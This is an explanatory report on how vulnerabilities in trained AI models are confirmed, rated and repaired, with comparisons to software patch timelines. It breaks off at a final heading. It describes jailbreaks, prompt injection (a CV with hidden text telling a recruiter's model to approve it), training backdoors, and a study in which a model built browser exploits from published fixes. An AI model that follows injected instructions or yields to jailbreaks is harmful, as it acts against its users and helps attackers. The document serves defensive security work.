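# Incident Response and Patch Latency for Vulnerabilities in Trained AI Models

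## What a vulnerability in a trained model is, and how its repair is timed

Vulnerability response is the work that follows when someone finds a way to abuse a product. The maker checks the report, limits the damage, repairs the product and gets the repair to users. Software companies have done this for decades, and developers of trained AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots or the vision models in cars, now have to do it too. Programmers write the rules of an ordinary program, whereas a trained model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the model's outputs fit a large body of example data.

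Patch latency is the time from the first report of a vulnerability until the systems in use are protected against it. This time could be longer or shorter for a model than for ordinary software. A model is harder to repair, but it often runs on its developer's own servers, where the developer can change it at will.

### Why a model's bad behaviour has no single address

When a program misbehaves, a programmer can usually find the lines responsible. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, describe an old vulnerability in the Linux operating system: a counter could turn negative, so an oversized value slipped past a size check. The repair that finally worked declared the counter to be a number that can't be negative, which took one extra word in the source code. That is small even for software, though not wildly so. For packages on npm, a registry of JavaScript code,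 *Lags in the Release, Adoption, and Propagation of npm Vulnerability Fixes* (2019) puts the median security fix at 10 lines. (The median release that carried such a fix changed 219 lines, most of them for other reasons.)

The first patch for a software vulnerability does not always fix it completely. Qi and colleagues collected 25,113 vulnerabilities with open-source patches from CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Of these, 1,646 had more than one patch on record, and in 641 cases a first attempt had only partly fixed the vulnerability. Even so, someone could eventually identify the faulty code.

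A trained model has nothing comparable to point to. Its weights connect layers of neurons, small units that each compute a number. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to work out what happens inside models, reports that single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. The computation behind one behaviour may also be spread across many components. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), researchers have also proposed superposition as a cause of models' weakness against deliberately altered inputs.

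Even a harmless fact is hard to locate in a trained model. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) applied causal tracing, a technique that looks for the layer contributing most to an answer, to GPT2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, three different wordings led the trace to layers 16, 12 and 20. The traces tended to land in the same region of the model, which narrows the search, but a programmer who got a different line number for each description of the same bug would keep looking.

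Knowing a flaw's location may not help much in repairing it. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) cites a finding by Hase and colleagues that the location tracing gives for a fact predicts almost nothing about where an edit to that fact succeeds. This seems to vary by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that write by filling in masked words, found a correlation between the two of 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in another. A repair team would have to find out how closely the two match in its own model.

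An edit aimed at one fact can also affect everything else the model does. In another *KnowledgeDebugger* test, an edit that changed China's location to Antarctica raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text fiftyfold. Perplexity is a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. A weakness in the editing formula caused the increase, and a corrected version avoids it, so the case shows that such damage can happen but is little evidence about editing in general.

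A fact is also an easier target than a complex behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that most methods for tracing a computation explain one output token (a word or part of a word), while complex behaviours unfold over long stretches of text. They add that finding a mechanism, and even confirming it by experiment, doesn't guarantee control over the behaviour. They regard these as open problems, not permanent barriers. *Through the Looking Glass* describes work by Gao and colleagues that gives this view some support. They trained models with most weights held at zero and recovered circuits small enough to reverse-engineer, but the models were less capable as a result.

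### The main kinds of vulnerability

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps an official taxonomy of attacks on models, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), with dozens of entries. Five kinds of attack are enough to show the range.

- A misclassified input is one that somebody has altered so that the model gives it the wrong label. (Specialists call the attack evasion.) The stock example is a stop sign that a car's vision model takes for a speed limit sign.
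- A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards should prevent. Picture a homework tutor that should only give hints, and a pupil who finds a wording that gets the finished essay out of it.
- Prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model then follows them against its user's interest. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's model to approve it.
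- Leaked training data is material that the model memorised in training and will repeat to a stranger, such as a private phone number that happened to sit on a web page in the training set.
- A backdoor is behaviour that someone planted during training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A plant-identification app might name every plant correctly, except that any photo with a small yellow sticker in it comes back as "tulip".

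Every model also depends on ordinary software, which has ordinary bugs. TensorFlow, an open-source library for building and running models, had 384 single-patch fixes in Qi and colleagues' data, more than any other project except Linux. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) say that existing practice handles a coding mistake in TensorFlow as it would one anywhere else. Their example already has a CVE ID, the catalogue's public identifier for one vulnerability in one product. Such a bug can be serious, and an attacker may use it to get at the model, but it can be fixed by patching the code. Repair is harder when the code runs as its programmers intended and the weights produce the bad behaviour.

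### Vulnerability, mitigation and repair

A model that works as built but still does the wrong thing can have a vulnerability under the most widely used definition. CERT/CC, a coordination centre for vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University, defines a vulnerability as any conditions or behaviours that let someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". The cause can be a software defect, a design decision, an unexpected interaction between systems or a change in the surroundings. Spring and colleagues, who worked at CERT/CC and the institute that houses it, illustrate the last cause with a borrowed analogy, that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before aeroplanes were invented. Similarly, a sticker on a stop sign became a security matter once cars began to read signs.

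The weak spot of the definition, for models, is the word "policy". The owner of a bank's server knows who may read the accounts. The policy of a chatbot may be a list of usage rules, or an instruction from the company that deployed it, or just what a reasonable person would expect, and people can disagree about whether a given answer broke it. Many complaints about models also involve no attacker. For these, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee use the wider term "flaw" in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024), meaning unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. A hiring model that marks down qualified women has a flaw in this sense, whether or not anyone exploits it. (Which of these problems deserve a CVE ID is a dispute of its own.)

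A developer can respond to a vulnerability with a mitigation, which makes it harder to exploit or less harmful but leaves it in place, or with a repair, which is a change meant to remove it. Qi and colleagues describe an example from conventional software. The teaching platform Chamilo accepted dangerous file uploads, and its developers first blocked direct access to the upload folders and restricted what browsers would do with risky files. The formal repair, which checked and disarmed the files themselves, followed 16 days later. For a model, the usual mitigation is a filter, a separate and smaller model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. The usual repair is a change to the weights.

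Some vulnerabilities may have no repair. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can remove the cause of SQL injection by writing queries that keep commands separate from data, because a database handles the two differently. A language model makes no such distinction. It receives a single stretch of text and predicts what comes next, regardless of who wrote each part. David C concludes that developers may never fully close prompt injection and should work on making it rarer and less damaging. He hedges this conclusion, which concerns the current design of language models, but it means that mitigation may be the only option for one of the five kinds of vulnerability above.

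### The stages of patch latency

Patch latency breaks down into six stages.

| Stage | What happens | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The developer tries to reproduce the reported behaviour and judges how serious it is | The developer accepts or rejects the report |
| Containment | The developer puts a mitigation in place, such as a filter | The mitigation works in the live system |
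| Repair | The developer changes the weights | A candidate model exists |
| Testing | The developer checks that the attack now fails and that nothing else has broken | The developer approves the candidate |
| Delivery | The developer moves the new model to its servers or publishes it for download | Users can get it |
| Uptake | Users, and companies that build on the model, switch over | The systems in use run the repaired model |

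The last two stages are separate from repair because CERT/CC distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance of it. Windows 10, for example, is a product, and a particular server running it is an instance. After the product is repaired, the vulnerability still has to be removed from every instance, often by other people. The time between a fix becoming public and its reaching users is called the patch gap.

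The stages can overlap or repeat. A developer can switch on a filter while still debating severity, and a candidate that fails its tests goes back for more repair. Sometimes a patch is found to be incomplete only after it is published. In the Linux case above, the first patch missed the negative numbers, and the complete one came 18 days later. In the meantime, the incomplete patch was in a public code repository, where it could have helped an attacker find the vulnerability.

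A quoted "time to fix" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which stages it covers. Qi and colleagues report that 31.7% of multi-patch fixes took more than a day. They measured from the first patch to the last, so the figure excludes the time developers took to produce the first patch and the time users took to install the patches. For models, the time to fix also depends on whether a filter counts as protection. Two developers could handle the same report in the same way and quote very different times if one measures until the filter is in place and the other until the new weights are.

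### Four predictions from 2022

In March 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, published *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), an early attempt to describe how vulnerabilities in trained models, and their repair, would differ from those in software. The paper proposes four differences and acknowledges that each has exceptions. The differences are best read as predictions, since developers had little experience repairing deployed models at the time.

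Lohn and Hoffman expected patching to be harder, because a model rarely contains a simple, localised mistake. Their main evidence was a competition to make image classifiers resist subtle noise patterns. The winning entry needed additional training on over a billion images, its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, and the attacks still worked more than half the time. They also noted that OpenAI had left a known bug in its GPT-3 model because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. Noise patterns in images are only one kind of attack, though. The prediction would look much weaker if developers of language models could fix a jailbreak cheaply and without making the model worse at other tasks.

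From this, Lohn and Hoffman also expected many systems to be inherently vulnerable, meaning that the vendor knows of a weakness but can't or won't remove it. A fix may be expensive, reduce performance, or make a different attack easier. For example, a change that stops attackers from hiding a tank in an image may make it easier to trick the model into detecting tanks that aren't there. They likened such models to the outdated Windows XP machines that left Britain's National Health Service exposed to the WannaCry attack in 2017, and expected responsibility to shift from vendors to users. David C's view of prompt injection, more than three years later, fits this prediction well.

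The third difference is that some models adapt to their users, so their copies are not identical. A phone's face-unlock feature learns its owner's face, so a deceptive input that opens one phone may not work on another. A software vendor can tell customers which version numbers are vulnerable and send them all the same patch. If every copy of a model is slightly different, it is harder to tell who is vulnerable, write one patch for everybody and check that it worked. How far this holds must depend on how the model is deployed, and it applies much less to a chatbot whose users all share one set of weights on the developer's servers than to a phone that keeps learning.

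Finally, Lohn and Hoffman thought that working exploits for models were less useful in practice than exploits for software. A pattern painted on a missile launcher might hide it from a vision model, but a single frame from a badly shaded angle could give it away. This prediction was the most tied to its date, and they qualified it with "to date" and "currently". Their examples depended on light, angles and physical access, whereas a jailbreak or an injected instruction is just text. The term "prompt injection" came into use later in 2022. By March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that people had demonstrated attacks on models under real-world conditions, with steadily growing sophistication and impact.

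Lohn and Hoffman drew on that fourth point when they advised researchers who report a vulnerability in a model to supply a working exploit more readily than they would for software. They argued this partly because such exploits did little harm, a reason that is weaker now. But it is still true, as they also argued, that a security team with a customised model often can't tell whether the model is vulnerable without trying the attack.

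## How fast conventional software is patched

Most figures on software patching measure either how long a vendor takes to produce a fix or how long its customers take to install it. For software that runs on customers' machines, patch latency includes both, plus any delay in between.

### Producing the fix

Project Zero, a team at Google, looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products and reports them to the companies or volunteers responsible for those products. Under the policy that Willis (2025) describes, these developers have 90 days to fix a vulnerability before the team publishes the details. If they fix it in time, the team waits up to 30 more days so that users can install the update.

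Schoen (2022) analysed the 376 reports that Project Zero made under its disclosure deadline from 2019 to 2021. The average fix took 67 days for bugs reported in 2019 and 52 days for those reported in 2021. Schoen warns that these times may be unusually short, because vendors trust Project Zero's reports and know that the team will publish the bugs if they miss the deadline.

Google Project Zero now keeps a public log of the vulnerabilities it reports. For those reported between June and December 2025, the median fix time was 75 days, and 13 of the 37 fixes took more than 90 days. For those reported in 2026, the median was 42 days across the 57 fixes logged by 3 November. The real improvement is probably smaller, because another 50 reports from 2026 were still open, six of them past the deadline, and the median doesn't include the slowest fixes until they are finished.

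The time taken to fix a vulnerability also varies a lot between products. In the 2026 log, the volunteers behind FreeType, a library for drawing fonts, fixed each of four vulnerabilities within four days, while a vulnerability in Imagination's PowerVR graphics technology took 101 days to fix.

Writing the patch may take only a small part of the time a vendor needs to fix a bug. Outsiders can't usually see how a vendor spends that time, but they can with open-source browsers, whose developers make code changes in public. Schoen used 75 browser bugs to separate the time until the patch appeared in the public code from the time until users could get a release containing it.

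| Browser | Average days from report to public patch | Average days from public patch to release |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 5.3 | 24.6 |
| Firefox | 16.6 | 21.1 |
| WebKit (the engine of Apple's Safari) | 11.6 | 61.1 |

Only eight of the bugs were in Firefox, so the figures in its row are unreliable. Chrome's developers typically had a patch within a week and then took more than three weeks to release it. Release schedules probably explain much of the delay elsewhere too. Microsoft averaged 83 days in the same period, and Schoen suspects this was partly because it released updates once a month.

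### Waiting for a release

The wait can be much longer when the vulnerable code is in a library, a component that other companies build into their own products. After the library's developers have a fix, those companies still have to add it to what they ship. Willis calls this delay the upstream patch gap.

Agarwal, in *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery*, describes a case from 2026 involving libIEC61850, an open-source library for communication inside electrical substations. An AI-assisted review found four vulnerabilities in it, and the most serious could let an outsider run code on the equipment without logging in. The maintainers confirmed the report and began to commit fixes within a day. Those fixes were visible to anyone from 8 May, but the first release that contained them came out on 23 July, 76 days later. The official warning came out on the same day, so for those 76 days an attacker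 who read the code changes could have known more than the substations' operators did. (The warning did not report any actual attacks.)

The 76 days cover only the first step. A company that sells substation equipment still has to build the new library into its product and test it, and then the operator has to find a time to install it, which may require a site visit. In Agarwal's other case, a toolkit for medical images called DCMTK, the maintainers also began fixing the code within a day, but they never issued a numbered release with the fixes. The warning could therefore only direct hospitals to a snapshot of the source code, and most hospitals can't rebuild a scanner's software from source.

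Two cases can't show how common such delays are, but Project Zero has run into the same problem often enough to change its policy. Since July 2025, within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, it has announced which product is affected, without technical details, so that companies downstream know a fix may be coming. Its log also has a column for when the first known user's device received the fix, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 fixes in 2026. According to one entry from 2025, Samsung fixed a vulnerability in its image software on 7 October, and the first phone known to have the fix, a Galaxy S24 Ultra, got it on 28 October.

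### Installing it

The best-known figure for how long organisations take to install patches comes from the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*. It covers the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps. The catalogue lists vulnerabilities that attackers have already used, which organisations have most reason to patch quickly. According to CyberScoop, Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that the median time to patch such a vulnerability fully was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that the data include more than a billion anonymised records from the security company Qualys.

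Verizon describes the 43 days as the "median time elapsed for a vulnerability to be fully patched by detection". The time is presumably measured from when a scan finds the vulnerability on an organisation's machines, in which case it excludes the time the vendor spent on the patch. The organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38%, and it isn't obvious how this fits with a median of 43 days. Either the median leaves out unfinished cases, or it counts each machine separately, so a company that forgot one server could have a low median without having fully fixed the vulnerability.

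The slowdown is more likely due to a heavier workload than to AI. The typical organisation had more of the catalogue's vulnerabilities to patch than in the previous year, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* points out that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. The workload has since grown. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* reports that Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 vulnerabilities in July 2026, a record.

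Adding Project Zero's median of 42 days to Verizon's 43 gives a rough estimate of three months from report to installed patch. The two medians cover different vulnerabilities, and attackers may have been using some of those in CISA's catalogue before the vendor knew about them. Patching a library inside industrial equipment would take longer than three months, while a browser that updates itself would take much less time.

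### What attackers can do in the patch gap

Turning a published fix into an attack used to take expertise and time, which gave some protection to users who hadn't installed the fix yet. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, tested whether this is still true. They gave the task to GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download.

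The experiment imitated an attacker with little skill and a small budget. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, publishes code changes before it ships them, so on the day a new version comes out, the fixes for the next one may already be public. For each version, the model could use only what was public on that day. It had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. Everything ran in an offline copy of the real environment.

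The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The whole study cost more than $100,000 because Ament and colleagues first had to build the test environment and run preliminary trials. A real attacker would also have some of those costs, so $1,000 is a better estimate for an additional attack than for the first.

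Against the most recent versions, the model needed a separate, unpublished vulnerability in addition to the published fixes. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which patched it in the 27 October release, and they expect this to make similar attacks harder. They also spent about $100,000 trying to attack Chrome without success, but they don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from attacks using better prompts or a stronger model. The experiment shows that the patch gap is dangerous for one major browser, but doesn't establish how far this applies to others.

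Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then ship them faster. Firefox was already deliberately delaying the publication of its security patches in Schoen's time. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, compared with three weeks or more in Schoen's data, but a week is still several times longer than the model needed. Keeping the source code secret doesn't solve the problem, because Anthropic has shown that its Mythos model can work out fixes from the finished Windows program alone.

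Attackers outside the laboratory are also getting faster. Axios quotes a researcher at the security firm Dream whose team watched an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical vulnerability was disclosed, and then use it against government customers.

### Shorter deadlines

Governments have responded by asking for faster patch installation. On 10 June 2026 CISA issued a binding order to US civilian agencies. Its notice, CISA (2026), gives as one reason that AI may shorten the time attackers need to turn a newly released patch into an attack. The order, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), bases each deadline on whether the machine can be reached from the internet, whether the vulnerability is in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attacker would gain total or partial control.

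*CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), by the security company Tenable, sets out the resulting deadlines. If attackers have already exploited a vulnerability and it gives them total control, the agency has three days to patch it and must also check whether anyone has broken in. The agency has 14 days for most other vulnerabilities in the catalogue and 60 for some lower risks. If the answers to all four questions are reassuring, the patch can wait for the next scheduled upgrade.

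The previous order gave agencies 14 days for nearly all recent vulnerabilities in the catalogue, so the new one is stricter for a few and more relaxed for many others. When CISA tried the scheme at one large agency, 1% of cases fell under the three-day limit and more than 60% could wait for an upgrade. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for approving cloud services, requires cloud providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026.

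India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, went further in May, advising organisations to deal with exploited vulnerabilities in their most important internet-facing systems within 12 hours "where feasible", according to CSO Online's *Indian CERT urges firms to contain exploited internet-facing flaws within 12 hours* (2026). The headline of Digital Terminal's *CERT-In Mandates 12-Hour Fix Window as AI-Powered Cyber Threats Escalate* calls this a mandate, but the article describes recommendations. Organisations can also meet the target without installing a patch, by applying a mitigation or disconnecting the system. The target is therefore more realistic than it sounds, and it isn't directly comparable with Verizon's 43 days.

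Vendors and maintainers will also have less time to patch vulnerabilities that Anthropic reports. The company uses its Claude models to look for vulnerabilities in other people's software, and until now it has given maintainers the customary 90 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for vulnerabilities of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest. Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that AI makes somebody else more likely to find the same vulnerability, so keeping it quiet protects users for less time.

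The new limits apply to reports made from 1 January 2027. Anthropic's full policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, allows a 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress and sets a target of seven days when attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability. Once a patch exists, the company generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details. The policy generally doesn't cover vulnerabilities that outsiders report in Anthropic's own products, so it doesn't show how fast the company repairs its models.

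Many maintainers may struggle to patch within 30 days. Only 19 of the 57 fixes in Project Zero's 2026 log met that limit, although those vendors had 90 days and might have been faster with a shorter deadline. The number of reports is also a problem. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some of the reports were only days old, so that share will rise. But finding vulnerabilities has become much easier, and many of the people who fix them are volunteers. If a vulnerability is published because its deadline passed without a patch, attackers learn of it at the same time as defenders.

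### Bug reports on machine-learning software

Ayala and Garcia collected 6,427 vulnerability reports for *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*. The reports came from huntr, a platform that pays people to find vulnerabilities in open-source software and pays maintainers to fix them. Huntr has specialised in AI and machine learning software since 2023, but the reports concern the code around models, not trained weights. The most common type of vulnerability, at 11.3%, was path traversal, an old problem in which a program lets outsiders reach files that should be off limits.

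Reviews of the machine-learning reports took 85.7 days on average. Ayala and Garcia place 81.5% of the reports in their "within 3 months" category, and only 3.3% were finished within a month. The average is close to the customary 90-day deadline, which suggests that review time may depend more on the deadline than on the difficulty of the work.

These are times to review a report, and a review doesn't always lead to a fix. Maintainers had fixed only 50.5% of the machine-learning vulnerabilities, compared with 99.7% of those in other software on the same platform. Ayala and Garcia take this as a sign that patches for machine-learning code are harder to write. They may be right, but maintainers had less time to fix the machine-learning vulnerabilities, because those reports mostly date from 2023 to early 2025 and the reports on other software from 2021 to 2023. The results are also preliminary.

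## Confirming a reported flaw and rating its severity

Patch latency is measured from the report, so it includes the time a developer spends confirming the flaw. This can be quick for ordinary software, because maintainers can run the reporter's exploit and it usually either works or doesn't. A language model is harder to check because it normally picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. The developer therefore has to find out how often the attack works.

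### Recreating the conditions

Before trying the attack, the developer needs to know what the reporter was using. A product name is not enough. A useful record covers:

- the exact model version and the date and time, because a developer can put new weights behind an old name;
- the access route, because a chat app, a programming interface and another company's product may each add their own hidden instructions;
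- the settings, especially the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words;
- any files, web pages or tools the model could use;
- the filters that were running, and their versions.

Filters are easy to overlook because a developer can change them without changing the model. Anthropic warns that the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model may change in response to feedback. A filter can also change which model answers. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks, which triggered a filter and switched the service to an older model, Opus 4.8. A reporter who missed such a switch would attribute the flaw to the wrong model, and the developer would test the wrong weights.

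Once the developer has matched the original conditions, it can change one thing at a time. For example, it can run the attack on an internal copy of the model without filters to see whether the model refuses on its own. The result helps the developer decide whether the filter team or the training team should work on a fix.

### Estimating the attack success rate

One success proves that the behaviour is possible, but is very weak evidence of how often it happens. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with any true rate from 2.5% to 100%. The reporter may also have tried 50 times and sent in only the attempt that worked.

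The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Any such figure is an estimate, so it should come with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of experiments. The statistician Edwin Wilson devised a formula that works reasonably well even for small samples. If a share p of n attempts succeeds, the two ends of the interval are

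(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

If an attack succeeds in three of 20 attempts, its measured success rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 36%. With 30 successes in 200 attempts, the rate is the same, but the interval narrows to between 11% and 21%. Small samples are therefore a poor guide to whether a mitigation has helped. If an attack worked three times in 20 before a filter update and once in 20 afterwards, the difference could easily be due to chance.

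Sometimes the developer can't reproduce the attack at all. Suppose 300 attempts all fail. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of that would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. For any higher rate the chance would be smaller still. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. (A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of attempts, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row.)

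### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

An attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts will probably work for an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 1%, that is about 63% for 100 attempts. So 300 failures in a row do not rule out such an attack.

Current models have rates in this range. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists the chance that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons will break a model's safeguards. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The table applies the formula to those two rates and to two round numbers.

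| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 13% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 5.7% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 44% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

These calculations are valid only if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and often they aren't. Suppose the developer's 300 attempts were 30 wordings tried ten times each, and the model always responds the same way to a given wording. The developer then has only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit on the rate rises from 1% to about 9.5%. Even that limit applies only to wordings similar to the ones tested.

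The assumption can also fail on the attacker's side. A benchmark's average of 1.4% might come from a few attacks that nearly always work and many that never do. The table would then overstate the danger from someone who kept repeating an attack that never works. It would understate the danger from a skilled attacker who learns from each refusal and improves the next attempt. The developer may also notice a run of suspicious requests and close the account before the hundredth try.

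For this reason, some testers measure the effort an attack takes. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which testers eventually jailbroke every system. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. The safety organisation FAR.AI measures effort in money. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. In two of them, FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak (one that works across a wide variety of harmful requests). They reported this as a likely minimum cost of over $14,000, which is more informative than a success rate of zero.

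### Deciding what counts as a success

A person or program has to read each answer and decide whether the attack worked. In *JADES*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an unresolved problem and find that existing methods often misjudge answers because they rely on poor proxies for success or on a single overall impression. For example, a method that only checks for refusals such as "I can't help with that" would count a page of nonsense as a successful jailbreak. Their method instead scores an answer in parts.

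Grading errors matter most when the true success rate is low. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of refusals as successes, a model that always refuses will appear to comply in about three of 300 attempts. People can catch most of these false positives by reading every apparent success, which is practical because there are few of them. Real successes that the grader marked as refusals are harder to find because they are scattered among hundreds of actual refusals.

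An answer can also comply with the request and still be useless. *The Jailbreak Tax* tested this with harmless subjects such as maths, where answers are easy to check. All eight jailbreaks it covers got models to answer maths questions they had been trained to refuse, but the answers were often much worse, with accuracy falling by up to 92%. A jailbreak that produces fluent but wrong instructions is still a failure of the safeguards. It is much less urgent than one that produces correct instructions, and a success rate alone would not distinguish the two.

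### Anthropic's severity scale

A developer with several confirmed jailbreaks has to decide which to deal with first. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that in early July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for this purpose. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic is developing it with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

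The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools already do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
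| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much human effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

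Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. If the model produces ten possible exploits and only an expert could tell which one works, the capability gain score goes down because the attacker still needs the expert. The assessor scores ease of weaponization as if the attacker already had the recipe.

A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other qualities. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. The assessor may raise this level if the calculation seems to underestimate the risk, but may not lower it. For example, the level may be raised if the jailbreak has already produced something dangerous, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, or if it is more dangerous in combination with other unfixed jailbreaks. The developer can also raise the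 level when it has no quick mitigation, so a long expected patch latency can raise a jailbreak's severity rating.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in very widely used logging software that was disclosed in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, it would have given an attacker something extremely valuable, and the scale would rate it as severe. If a jailbreak produced the same result today, the capability gain would be zero and the rating would be CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell.

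This makes sense as a measure of what a jailbreak adds, but it also means a rating can go out of date. A jailbreak could drop a level because a competitor released a similar model, or rise because someone posted the technique online. The scale may also treat retries poorly. An attack that works once in 100 attempts would tend to score low for ease of weaponization, even though that axis is supposed to measure human effort and a short script can make 100 attempts with hardly any. An assessor would need to ask whether each retry takes skill or just computing time.

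### How the scale compares with CVSS

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. The base score, the part people usually quote, depends on how an attacker can reach the system, what access or help they need, and how much damage they can do to its data and operation. Log4Shell received the maximum of 10 and would get the same score today, because the base score doesn't depend on the date or on what other tools exist.

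The two scales also measure harm in different places. CVSS mainly rates the danger to the vulnerable system and to systems connected to it. A jailbroken model may keep running normally while it helps someone attack a distant hospital, and a score based on damage to the model's own servers would leave out that harm.

CVSS has been a poor guide to what to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research suggesting that choosing vulnerabilities by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random. The base score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a vulnerability or whether the affected machine is connected to the internet. CISA's June 2026 order bases deadlines on questions like these, and Resilient Cyber describes it as a formal replacement for deadlines driven by CVSS. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given vulnerability within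 30 days.

Anthropic's scale partly fills this gap with its discoverability axis, but that axis measures how easily someone could find a technique, not whether anyone is using it. Developers of hosted models could often look for actual use by searching their own records for signs of the attack, whereas a software company usually can't see what happens on its customers' machines.

A larger omission is the setting in which the model works. Resilient Cyber gives the example of a jailbreak that has different consequences in a customer-service chatbot than in a model that can operate a company's live systems by itself. The developer may not know what each customer has connected to the model, so the customer would have to adjust the rating, as companies are supposed to do with CVSS scores. Resilient Cyber expects that most customers won't.

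There are competing scales too. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes a score from 0 to 10 based on how much prohibited content a model produces. The security organisation OWASP is developing a scale for AI vulnerabilities in general, including poisoned training data. This breadth is useful because a cyber jailbreak scale can't rate a leaked phone number or a misread stop sign. But if every developer and regulator picks a different scale, people will need to know which one was used to understand a "high severity" rating.

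### Who does the rating

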